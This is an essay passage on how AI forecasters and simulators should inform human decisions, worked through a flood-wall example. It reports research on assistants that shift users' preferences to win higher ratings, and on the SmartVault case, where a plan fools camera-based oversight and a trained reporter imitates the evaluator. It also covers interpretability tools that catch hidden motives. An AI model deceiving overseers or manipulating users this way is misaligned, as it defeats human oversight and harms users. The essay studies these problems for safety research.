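| Maximises long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run system with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run system scored best on the usual measure, yet its content had slightly negative value by its users' original preferences. The penalty greatly reduced the shift in preferences, with some loss of engagement. The penalized system did well partly because the researchers trained it on all three measures in the table. They also designed the simulated users so that a system would gain by changing their preferences. The experiment shows how this incentive works, but not how often it affects real recommenders. The system that looked only one step ahead also shifted preferences, though less, so a system can change its users without planning to.

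A predictor rewarded only for accuracy has no direct incentive to change what people want. Its Brier score depends on the forecast and the outcome, so it doesn't improve just because a reader starts to care more about floods. The predictor could gain indirectly if the reader's reaction affected the outcome, as with a self-fulfilling prediction. A predictor rewarded for user satisfaction gains directly from changing what users want if the change makes them easier to please, because they then give higher ratings.

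Simulated hindsight doesn't remove that incentive. The theory that Liang and colleagues used to justify RLHS assumes that each customer's preferences are fixed and that the assistant can influence only the customer's beliefs and actions. Suppose the assistant instead persuades a customer who wanted an 8K television that resolution hardly matters. The customer buys the cheap television B, sees from the simulated outcome that it lacks 8K, and still gives the assistant a high rating. The purchase is worth −1 by the customer's original preferences and 1 by the new ones.

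### What should count as preserving values?

A definition that allowed no change in values at all would be too strict, as Carroll and colleagues recognise, because people's preferences change all the time and a system that worked to keep them fixed would also be interfering. A council member who visits a threatened neighbourhood and comes to care about it, for example, hasn't suffered any harm.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) considers several standards for an AI whose user's preferences may change. The AI could serve the preferences the user has at the start, those they have at the end, those they would have developed naturally, or a "privileged" set that someone has chosen as authoritative.

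Suppose a student values an evening of chess at 6 and an evening of opera at 2, but would value opera at 9 after a year of listening to it. Initial preferences favour chess and final preferences favour opera. Final preferences seem the better standard here, but they can't distinguish education from addiction, since someone might also value an evening of gambling at 2 now and at 9 once addicted. Natural preferences can't distinguish them either if neither change would have happened without the system. The 2024 paper argues that the formal structure of the problem isn't enough to identify the correct standard.

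In *Moral Realism* (1986), the philosopher Peter Railton offered a standard for telling improvements from other changes. On his account, what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of that person would want the actual person to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would be hard to digest. If he knew, he would want his actual self to drink clear liquids. Railton asks what the informed Lonnie would want for the actual Lonnie, rather than for himself, because the two are in different situations. For instance, only the actual Lonnie would benefit from a doctor's advice.

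By Railton's standard, a forecast that changes someone's values can be an improvement. A council member who reads what happened to displaced families elsewhere may give displacement more weight, and might give it even more if fully informed. But partial information can lead people away from what they would want with full information. If a forecast describes the 40 displaced households in detail and flood victims only as a percentage, the council member may give displacement more weight than if they could picture both equally well.

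Nobody is ever fully informed, so a machine that used this standard would have to predict what the informed person would want. Christiano's worry about very long reflection also applies here. An overseer who thought for long enough might come to care less about the real world, or become convinced that they were living in a simulation. Christiano preferred to rely on shorter reflection under ordinary conditions, such as a few hours at a desk, and to strengthen overseers gradually through his chain of assistants. This makes sudden changes less likely, but a long series of small changes, each acceptable to the overseer at the time, could still end with values that the first overseer would have rejected.

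A more practical standard is to accept only changes that the person would endorse if they understood how the changes came about. Their answer can depend on when they are asked. Someone won over by a flatterer may defend the flattery afterwards, just as Demski's manipulated human gives high ratings. Asking beforehand avoids this problem, but the student who has never listened to opera can't fully appreciate what they might come to love. Requiring approval both before and after would exclude most manipulation, but also some worthwhile changes.

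Participants in Green and Chen's loan study who saw the scores seem to have given risk more weight in their decisions, while saying that it deserved slightly less. They would probably not have endorsed this change. By contrast, a council member who cares more about displacement after reading about real families could explain the change to colleagues and still stand by it.

Some people seem to want advice that disputes their decisions but not their values. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants chose which of three AI advisers to ask about a dilemma between values. They chose the adviser that shared their reasons but recommended a different decision 40% of the time, the one that agreed with both their reasons and their decision 31% of the time, and the one that agreed only with their decision 29% of the time. The preference is modest, but the most popular adviser was also the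 one most like a good forecast, because it left people's values alone and gave them a reason to reconsider how to act on them.

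## When do displayed predictions mislead the judge?

The way a predictor presents the future can lead a council member to approve a bad plan, even if the member's values never change. The most obvious example is an assistant that inflates a user's expectations, but predictions can also mislead people when nothing in the system has an incentive to deceive them.

### The best of many plans

Suppose a city uses a predictor to compare 100 embankment designs, none of which would save any money. The predictor's estimates of yearly savings are right on average, but their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 million. If the council sees only the design with the highest estimate, that design will appear to save about 2.5 million a year on average.

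Even when each of 100 estimates is unbiased, the highest one tends to be too high, because picking the highest favors estimates with large upward errors. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, and it gets worse as more estimates are compared.

| Designs compared | Apparent savings of the best one (millions) | True savings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0 |
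| 100 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 0 |

A council member who sees only the winning design can't tell which row applies, so the display should at least show how many designs the predictor compared.

Real designs differ in quality, which makes the problem milder. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to some of their simulation results, confirmed that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart. Suppose the true savings also have a standard deviation of 1 million. Half of the variation in the estimates then comes from real differences between designs, so about half of the best-looking design's apparent lead is real. The best-looking of 100 designs will appear to save about 3.5 million but actually save about 1.8 million.

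The usual remedy is to discount every estimate before comparing them, as Muehlhauser (2011) recommends in *The optimizer's curse and how to beat it*. If v is the variance of the true values and e the variance of the predictor's errors, then

discounted estimate = average + v / (v + e) × (estimate − average)

The city can work out v from its own data. If the 100 estimates have a variance of 2, and the predictor's past errors had a variance of 1, real differences presumably account for the remaining 1. Statisticians call the general method hierarchical Bayesian analysis. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, Smith and Winkler's article and a similar one published a year later both used it.

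Discounting can change which plan wins if the predictor knows more about some plans than others. Suppose the estimated savings are 1.5 million for an ordinary embankment, with a typical error of 0.5 million, and 3 million for a novel floating barrier, with a typical error of 2 million. With an average of 0 and v = 1, discounting reduces the embankment's estimate to four fifths of its original value, or 1.2 million, and the barrier's to one fifth, or 0.6 million, so the embankment now ranks first. The best correction also depends on its purpose, according to *Valuing Winners* (2026). A treasurer who needs a realistic budget for the winning plan may need a different correction from an engineer who wants to avoid picking an inferior plan.

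With ordinary errors, a longer search still finds better plans, even though the chosen plan falls further short of its prediction. That can change if a few plans trigger a fault in the predictor. Suppose one design in 1,000 triggers such a fault, so it appears to save 10 million but would really lose 5 million. The other designs vary as before.

| Designs compared | Chance that at least one triggers the fault | Average true savings of the winner (millions) |
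|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.0 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −2.3 |

The standard discount doesn't help here, because it halves the faulty design's 10 million to 5 million, which is still higher than any other design's figure. Comparing 100 designs instead of 1,000 does help, because the smaller set is much less likely to include a faulty design.

A predictor with a good record on past cases can still overrate the winning plan, because its calibration is an average over many cases and the winning plan is not a typical one. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, examined 55 papers from the journal *Management Science* that reported the benefits of a decision policy learned from data. All but two used a method that lets the winner's curse inflate the promised benefits. Bastani and colleagues proved that large false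 benefits can appear even if the models are accurate and well calibrated, and even if researchers evaluate the policy on separate data.

A second predictor's estimate is useful only to the extent that its errors are independent of the first's. For the 100 worthless designs, a second predictor with unrelated errors would on average estimate the winner's value correctly, at 0. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the second estimate would still average about 1.25 million. A small trial of the winning plan is better evidence, if the city can afford one.

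### A good picture of a bad outcome

Even without selection error, a prediction may cover only part of what will happen. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. An AI system controls the building's many devices. Given a possible sequence of actions, the system's predictor produces the video that the security camera would record. People can't follow the actions, so they judge the predicted video. The system then carries out a sequence whose video looks good.

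A predicted video of the diamond on its pedestal would look the same if a thief had swapped the diamond for a fake or put a picture in front of the camera. The prediction is accurate, since the camera will show exactly that image. The people watching have sound values and would reject the plan if they knew about the theft, but they approve it because the video doesn't show the theft.

More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on them, because a capable enough system could find plans that make the extra cameras show false images too. They propose questioning the predictor, which must in some sense represent the tampering in order to predict what a tampered camera will show. Developers could add a "reporter", a part of the model that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. If the answer is no,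 people can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would work. A reporter would also help an overseer who relies on a stronger predictor's forecast when giving approval.

The reporter is hard to train because developers can reward correct answers only where people know the truth. They would start with simple situations and hope that honesty carries over to complicated ones. Christiano and colleagues' main counterexample is a reporter that learns to give the answer a person would give after watching the video. They call it the "human simulator", as opposed to the "direct translator", which reports what the predictor represents.

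A direct translator reports what the prediction model knows, while a human simulator reports what a person would believe after watching the video. In simple situations they give identical answers, so even perfect labels can't show which one training has produced. Suppose people mislabel 1% of the videos in a predictable way. Training then favours the human simulator, because it copies their mistakes and scores 100%, while the direct translator scores 99%.

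One later idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator ignores most of that state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a reporter could earn this reward while revealing nothing about the theft. It could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any story consistent with the video.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the counterexample as a theorem. They first show that correct feedback rewards honesty if a system is capable enough and has enough information. But if the evaluator will make mistakes in some situations outside the training set, training may produce a system that imitates the evaluator, even if all the training feedback was correct. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and a system can learn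 their pattern, every fully capable system will imitate the evaluator.

The result for perfect feedback shows what training could produce, but not how likely that is. It also assumes that training doesn't favour some systems over others that perform equally well. Real training might favour honest reporters, for example because direct translation is simpler, but nobody has shown that it does. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling a model during training how good its oversight is, then asking it to behave as if the oversight were ideal. The model would still have to extrapolate to better oversight than it had in training.

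The theorem does not rule out methods that look inside a model, and these have improved. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to read another model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) and answer questions about them. When tested on models that hinted at a secret word but never stated it, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. In a test with hidden instructions, it succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 52%.

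Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method for turning activations into text without human labels. One copy of a model writes the text, a second copy tries to reconstruct the activations from the text alone, and training rewards accurate reconstruction. Because nobody judges whether the text is true, training doesn't directly favour whatever people find plausible. In a coding test, the texts suggested 16% of the time that Claude suspected it was being tested, although it never said so. In another test, auditors looking for the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model found it 12% to 15% of the time with the method and less than 3% of the time without it.

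This is real progress, but a council couldn't rely on a reader that misses most secrets. Anthropic warns that the texts sometimes contain invented details. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that the confidence some oracles state is almost unrelated to whether they are right, and *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can leave an oracle unable to detect particular concepts. Researchers could check the answers in the main tests because they had chosen the secrets, but people can't check the answers to the most important questions in the SmartVault.

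Christiano's research centre now hopes to explain the mechanisms behind a network's behaviour and use that explanation to predict when its answers would stop being truthful. In *Returning to ARC*, written after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, he gives the centre about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

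A forecast can also mislead by helping to cause the outcome it describes. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call predictions "performative" when they influence what they predict. Their example is a bank that charges higher interest to borrowers it thinks might default. The higher interest makes the loan harder to repay and default more likely.

Suppose a borrower has a 10% chance of default at the normal rate and a 20% chance at the high rate, and the bank charges the high rate whenever the forecast is above 15%. A forecast of 20% leads to the high rate, and 20% of these borrowers default. A forecast of 10% would have been just as accurate, because it would have led to the normal rate. A loan officer who checks the bank's records will see that the 20% forecasts were accurate, but not that 10% forecasts would have halved the defaults.

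Developers often respond to such effects by retraining the predictor on new data. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if small changes in the predictor have only small effects on the outcomes and some technical conditions hold. The result is a "stable" predictor, meaning the best one for the outcomes it brings about. Without those conditions, retraining may never converge. For example, if a forecast above 50% prevents an event and a forecast below 50% lets it happen, the retrained forecast alternates between 0% and 100% forever.

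A stable forecast also doesn't necessarily get the best score. In an adapted version of another of their examples, a coin has a 70% chance of heads if the forecast is 50%, and that chance rises by 2 percentage points for every 10 points added to the forecast.

| Forecast of heads | Actual chance of heads | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

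The stable forecast, 75%, comes true exactly, but a forecast of 83% scores slightly better because the exaggeration makes the coin more predictable. Rewarding a predictor for the accuracy of its published forecasts therefore encourages exaggeration. Even a predictor that is well calibrated on the outcomes it influences can have the largest possible average error, as *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves.

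Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, designed a predictor with no reason to influence anything. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call it the counterfactual oracle. After it produces an answer, a random draw decides what happens next:

- Usually, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down, and then people read the answer.
- Occasionally, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

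The oracle can earn a reward only if nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating readers. It does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read the answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on 26 invented companies. If investors saw a forecast, a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 and received a forecast of 6 earned 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. A predictor retrained on published results would next forecast 7.8, then 8.9, and eventually settle at 10.5, the only forecast that comes true once investors have read it. The counterfactual oracle learned to forecast 6, which is what the company would earn if investors saw no forecast but less than the 7.8 it earns when they see this one.

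A warning should predict what will happen if nobody acts, as when a council wants to know whether the river will flood if it does nothing, so that it can act. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes this point about risks in general, where people want forecasts that help them prevent the predicted outcome. An ordinary predictor rewarded for accuracy would be penalised for a flood warning that led the council to prevent the flood.

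The design is less convenient for choosing between plans. The automatic system can score a forecast about a medical treatment only if somebody tries the treatment after a secret answer, and a city would sometimes have to build a wall without reading the forecast for it. People also must not ask a second oracle the same question after a secret answer, because the first could then be predicting a world that the second has influenced. Training data accumulate slowly too. If one answer in 100 stays secret, 1,000 scored answers require about 100,000 questions. The 2021 paper avoids keeping real answers secret by having the oracle plan in an imagined world where nobody reads the answer, but the result then depends on how good the imagined world is.

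In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a predictor that learns from a fixed set of data, and nothing that happens after people read its forecasts affects its training. The data also distinguish "someone claimed that the wall is sound" from "the wall is sound", which should make the predictor less likely to simply repeat what people would say. Bengio and colleagues argue that, under their assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a predictor that causes serious harm through coordinated errors. But they specify only what the labelling of claims and facts must achieve, not a finished method for doing it. Their argument also doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.

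A forecast can influence people even when the forecaster has no incentive to influence them. For example, a forecast that a bank will probably fail could start a run on it. Whoever publishes the forecast has to consider that effect separately from the forecaster's incentives.

### Forecasts that nobody can check in time

Most mistaken forecasts are eventually discovered, but a council deciding on a flood wall can't wait fifty years to find out whether the predictor was right. Even fifty years without a flood would barely help the council tell whether the annual flood risk is 2% or 3%, because the chance of seeing no floods in that time is 36% at the lower risk and 22% at the higher. A standard statistical test would need about 1,750 independent years of records to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

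Researchers can combine records from many towns, but one storm may flood twenty of them at once, so those twenty towns provide much less information than twenty independent cases would. Old forecasts are also often unusable. Open Philanthropy found that past long-range forecasts were often too imprecise to score, and that the information needed to check a precise one may be secret, unreliable or no longer collected.

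The best available test is in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, where Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored predictions that people had made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. The forecasters estimated the chance that particular countries would openly become nuclear powers, and in 1997 also the chance that borders would change. The table gives average Brier scores over all three periods.

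| Topic | Specialists | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Over 10 and 25 years, the nuclear specialists clearly beat both a forecast of no change and a forecast based on how often such changes actually occurred, so some long-range forecasting is possible. Specialists on borders did no better than anyone else. Forecasts further ahead were less accurate. Each extra year added about 0.002 to the average Brier score for nuclear weapons and 0.005 for borders, so a border forecast for 25 years ahead scored about 0.1 worse than one for 5 years ahead.

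Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance. They describe the evidence as limited. Only 4 of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 were nuclear specialists. India, Pakistan and North Korea were the only countries whose nuclear status changed, so a different decision by one government could have altered the scores considerably.

Language models have no such record. Nobody can fairly test a current model on a question from 1997, because its training data describe what happened afterwards.

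Learned simulators also seem to have no track record of long-range prediction, and high accuracy over one step can mislead people about accuracy over many steps. Bhamidipaty and colleagues' corrected maze simulator was 97.2% accurate. If that figure applies to each step and errors are independent, the simulator would get all 20 steps of a sequence right only 57% of the time. Some errors may cancel out or not matter, but others could make all later predictions wrong.

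When long-range results aren't available, people often judge a predictor by its calibration on short-range questions. A predictor is well calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the events to which it gives a 20% chance happen. Good calibration is useful evidence that it handles uncertainty sensibly on questions of that kind. But a predictor that gave every flood plan the same average risk could be perfectly calibrated and still be no help in choosing between them. Among Tetlock's nuclear forecasters, specialists and non-specialists had similar calibration, with scores of 0.002 and 0.003 on the part of the Brier score that measures it. Yet the non-specialists' total score was two thirds worse, mainly because the specialists were better at telling which countries were likely to build a bomb.

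Success on short-range questions may still indicate some long-range skill. In Tetlock's data, specialists had a short-range advantage on nuclear weapons but not on borders, and accuracy fell more slowly with time on nuclear weapons than on borders. But this comparison covers only two topics, and short-range questions can't test whether a predictor understands causes that take decades to matter, such as a river slowly filling with silt.

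A council can at least check whether a predictor's long-range forecasts are consistent with its short-range ones. If the yearly risk is constant and the years are independent, a risk of f a year becomes a risk over T years of

1 − (1 − f)^T

A predictor that gives a flood risk of 2% a year and 20% over thirty years has made a mistake, because 2% a year amounts to 45% over thirty years. Checking whether predictions are consistent with each other catches bad arithmetic and some careless reasoning. But a predictor that gives 3% a year and 60% over thirty years passes this check, even if the true risk is 2% a year.

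## How should the work be divided between predictor and person?

A council can't check a fifty-year flood forecast before it builds, so it has to decide in advance how much weight to give the forecast. It can divide the work in four main ways.

| Arrangement | Who sets the probabilities | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The person, after seeing the machine's forecast | The person |
| Averaging | A fixed rule that combines both forecasts | The person |
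| Judging outcomes | The machine | The person, who judges only how good the outcomes are |
| Veto | The machine | The machine, unless the person stops it |

Suppose the machine predicts a yearly flood risk of 2% for plan A and 3% for plan B, while a council member thinks the risk is 4% for both. After careful thought, the member puts the harm of displacement at 10,000 a year for each of plan A's 40 households, or 0.4 million a year in total. A flood would still cause 100 million in damage. The table shows the expected yearly cost of each plan in millions.

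| Arrangement | Plan A | Plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice, if the member ignores the machine | 4.4 | 4.0 | B |
| Averaging with equal weights | 3.4 | 3.5 | A |
| Judging outcomes | 2.4 | 3.0 | A |
| Veto, with a formula that counts only flood damage | 2.0 | 3.0 | A, unless the council objects |

If the machine is right, the member costs the city 0.6 million a year by ignoring it. But the member may know that the pumps are broken and that neither plan will work as designed without them. If both risks really are 4%, only advice leads to the better plan.

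If the harm is instead 40,000 per household, plan B wins under the first three arrangements, but the machine with a veto still results in plan A unless somebody notices the households in time.

### What each arrangement gets wrong

Advice is the only arrangement that lets a person correct the machine's probabilities outright. It also lets people overrule a good forecast or copy a bad one. It was the usual arrangement in the experiments where people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone.

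Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found similar problems among professional radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Seeing an AI's predictions didn't improve the radiologists' diagnoses on average, though seeing the patient's clinical history did. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its prediction as independent evidence, although it came from the same X-ray they were looking at. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, hospitals should usually give a case to either a radiologist or the AI, not both.

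Averaging the machine's forecast with the person's stops people from discarding the machine's, and it improves accuracy when the two make sufficiently different errors. But a fixed weight doesn't adjust for broken pumps. It would be better for the council member to tell the machine about the pumps and have it forecast again.

Judging outcomes would allow the same correction, as long as the council can add evidence and ask for a new forecast. It protects the decision from people's poor feel for small probabilities, but any error left in the machine's forecast carries over into the choice. A display can also change how much weight people give to risk. There is little direct evidence for this arrangement. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues assigned people and machines separate parts of a task in advance, too few to tell whether doing so helps.

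A veto saves the most time, since people act only when something looks wrong. Its value depends on how rare bad decisions are. Suppose 10 of a machine's 1,000 decisions are bad, and a reviewer stops 80% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones. The reviewer then stops 8 bad decisions and about 50 good ones, so roughly six vetoes in seven are mistakes. The review is still worthwhile if a bad decision does more than about six times as much harm as wrongly stopping a good one, which is plausible for decisions about flood walls but much less so for bread orders.

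### Asking for the person's forecast first

A simple way to make people think for themselves is to have them answer before they see the machine's answer. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tried this with 19 veterinary radiologists looking for abnormalities in X-rays (*Who Goes First?*, 2022). Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion.

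*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment in which 199 people used an AI's suggestions to replace ingredients in meals. In one version, participants made a decision before seeing the AI's suggestion; in others, they had to wait for it or ask for it. Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing the AI's suggestion and explanation. Participants tended to like the most effective designs least, and people who enjoy demanding thought benefited most.

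Answering first therefore seems to make people more independent without making them much better at telling good advice from bad. That independence helps when the machine is often wrong but does harm when it is usually right. Ming's Validators, who already had a guess when they consulted the model, were the least accurate group in that study.

An organisation can still use the person's first answer. Because the person gives it before seeing the machine's, its errors keep whatever independence they have from the machine's errors, and averaging needs that independence. The organisation could record both forecasts and combine them by rule, without asking the person to revise theirs.

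### Ranges and reasons

Giving a numerical range to show uncertainty lowered people's trust only slightly in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website (Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers*, 2020). Most of the drop in trust came from versions that expressed the uncertainty in words. These results are relevant to forecasters, who sometimes fear that admitting uncertainty will lose them the public's trust. But the experiments used numbers about the present, such as unemployment, and people may react differently to forecasts.

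In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (2012), Joslyn and LeClerc asked participants to use weather forecasts to decide whether to treat roads against ice overnight. Those who saw the probability of freezing made better decisions and trusted the forecast more than those who saw only a predicted temperature.

A council that must decide today may not need a range around a flood risk, because the expected loss depends only on the average. The range matters if the council can wait. Suppose plan A's risk is equally likely to be 1% or 4%, and plan B's is 3%. Counting only flood damage, A costs 2.5 million a year on average and B costs 3 million, so a council that saw only A's average of 2.5% would build A. If a survey could reveal A's true risk, the council would build A at 1% and B otherwise, for an average cost of 2 million a year.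 The survey is therefore worth up to half a million a year, but the council couldn't calculate that from A's average alone.

In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues found that explaining an AI's answer made people more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. But in five studies with 731 people who were solving mazes with an AI's help, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues found that explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard to check unaided and the explanation made checking much easier (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2023).

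A forecast's reasons often fail that test. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, that an agent can reach a conclusion its earlier steps don't support. This is particularly hard to detect in forecasting because nobody knows the outcome yet. A council would do better with reasons it can check, such as river gauge readings, than with a fluent paragraph about the catchment.

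### Sending only some cases to the person

The division of work can vary from case to case. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky compared ways of routing cases in an online fact-checking experiment (*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2025). The best policy they found let the AI decide when it was confident and sent the uncertain cases to people, who also saw the AI's prediction. Nearly all the benefit came from the automated cases. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing, partly because they trusted their own judgement too much and made less effort when the AI seemed confident.

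A Swedish breast-cancer screening trial with 105,934 women used routing in ordinary medical practice. In half of the trial, two radiologists read each scan, as is usual. In the other half, an AI rated the risk, and two radiologists read only the highest-risk scans, while one radiologist read each of the rest. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues reported in 2025 that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with the usual method, and reduced the number of readings by 44% without a significant rise in false alarms. Radiologists in the AI group also saw the AI's marks on suspicious areas, so the trial can't separate the effect of routing from the effect of advice.

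Disagreement can decide which cases get more attention, too. In the "hybrid confirmation tree", a person and a machine answer separately, and a second person decides if they disagree. Suppose people are right 70% of the time, the machine is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The first two agree on the right answer in 56% of cases and disagree in 38%. Overall accuracy is then

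0.56 + 0.38 × 0.7 = 0.826

This arrangement beats the machine alone and needs a second person in fewer than two in five cases. But if people and the machine make the same mistakes, they will more often agree on a wrong answer that nobody checks.

Routing by confidence has a similar weakness. A faulty predictor may be most confident where it is most wrong, as with the embankment that appeared to save 10 million but would have lost 5 million. A city that reviews only low-confidence predictions would miss that error, so it should also review a random sample of high-confidence ones.

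### Vote on values, bet on beliefs

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a form of government in which people judge outcomes and leave the predictions to others. In *Futarchy* (2000), he suggested that elected representatives should define national welfare and measure it after the fact, while speculators bet on which policies would raise it. A policy would become law if market prices clearly indicated that it would raise welfare. Hanson argued that much of the difference in wealth between nations arises because poor countries, many of them democracies, adopt bad policies more often. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he described democracy as a way of combining both values and information. He thinks it handles information badly, and wants to replace only that part.

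To decide whether to build a flood wall, the city would open two markets. Traders in one would bet on future welfare if the city builds the wall, and traders in the other would bet on future welfare if it doesn't. After the decision, the market for the rejected option would cancel its bets and return the money. No trader has to judge whether flooding is worse than displacement.

Futarchy differs from showing a council the predicted outcomes because representatives turn the public's values into an official formula for welfare before anyone sees a particular plan. The 40 displaced households count only if the formula includes them. The economist Tyler Cowen has said he would bet against futarchy because he doubts that people can separate values from beliefs so easily.

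The main technical objection is that a market's prices reflect what a decision would reveal as well as what it would cause. Alexander gives the example of an AI asked whether Gavin Newsom or Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would be more likely to win the presidency if the Democrats nominated them. The AI might pick Ocasio-Cortez even if Newsom would be the stronger candidate in every situation, because her nomination would suggest an economic crisis, and a crisis would help any Democrat.

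The same thing can happen with the flood wall. Suppose the river is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and only the city's engineers will learn which before the city decides whether to build. The wall would halve the expected annual loss either way, from 6 million to 3 million if the river is dangerous and from 1 million to 0.5 million if it is safe. If traders expect the city to build only on a dangerous river, they will predict a loss of 3 million with a wall and 1 million without. The wall then looks harmful, even though every trader knows it would reduce the loss on either kind of river.

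In *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?*, Hanson (2013) partly answers this objection with a comparison. He argues that people who recommend policies because statistical regressions suggest they will raise GDP should be willing to accept similar advice from markets. Regressions can also confuse correlation with cause. The comparison shows that markets may be no worse than a method governments already use, but it doesn't show that the price of the wall is right.

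In later writing, Hanson replies more directly that the distortion arises when decision-makers know something traders don't. If the engineers could trade, prices would reflect their knowledge before the decision, and the market prices for a dangerous river would correctly predict losses of 3 million with a wall and 6 million without. The city could also make some decisions at random and count only the bets on those decisions. Traders would then predict average losses of 1.75 million with a wall and 3.5 million without. Both remedies work in the example, but the random decisions would sometimes leave a dangerous river without a wall.

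### Forecasting services and policy simulators

A person who consults an AI forecaster can ask what a policy would cause, without writing a contract that traders might exploit. Alexander admits that nobody has a sure way to score the answer afterwards. The company FutureSearch added causal conditional forecasts to its service after reading a draft of Alexander's essay.

In mid-2026, FutureSearch was the only specialised AI forecaster Alexander knew of that anyone could use. Alexander asked it how likely the rate of common colds in the United States was to halve by 2040. Its answer, 7%, took five minutes, cost $8 and cited 212 sources. A rival service called Preseen, then in a closed trial, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. This agreement is reassuring only to the extent that the three forecasters' errors are independent.

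People who use these services can still reject the answer. Alexander also asked about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, a cause he supports. FutureSearch put the chance at 1% and Preseen at 2.2%. Alexander decided that such systems are not good at this kind of question, and he stayed hopeful. He may well be right, since nobody has tested them much on unusual long-term events, but he noticed that he had rejected their forecasts the first time they seriously conflicted with his views. If people judged only outcomes and left predictions to the machines, he would have had to plan around the 1%.

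For elections, Alexander would prefer an assistant that describes what the world might look like under each candidate and discusses with the voter which world is better, without recommending a candidate. This is human-judged prediction for private citizens, and the result depends heavily on which features of each world the assistant describes.

Businesses and public bodies are trying language models for forecasts in finance, health, energy and other fields, but the models don't always help. Xu and colleagues cite a test in which removing the language model from several forecasting systems left their accuracy unchanged or improved it. A city with good river records may do better with an ordinary flood model, and use a language model only to find news the records don't yet contain.

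Governments have long used simulations to compare policies, for instance on climate change and during the Covid pandemic. *From Prediction to Foresight* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) describes AI tools that could extend this work by simulating policy instruments or searching through research, though many were still prototypes. A 2024 government report found that 37% of British departments were actively using AI, but for all kinds of work. In the Australian state of Victoria, a system that monitors symptoms reported in hospitals helped officials find six public-health problems within four months. It detected existing problems, which is easier than predicting what a new policy would do.

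Pérez-Ortiz wants prediction tools to support policymakers' judgement rather than replace it. A single prediction can make the future look fixed, so she wants policymakers to explore several possible futures, including unlikely and desirable ones. She also warns that a published forecast can help bring about what it predicts. Presenting several scenarios makes this less likely, but they are less useful to a council estimating expected costs unless someone assigns them probabilities.

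### The 2026 dispute over who decides

In November 2026 the leaders of AI companies argued publicly about how much people should leave to machines. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios, describes a view common inside Anthropic, which makes Claude. People familiar with internal discussions said some employees agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems.

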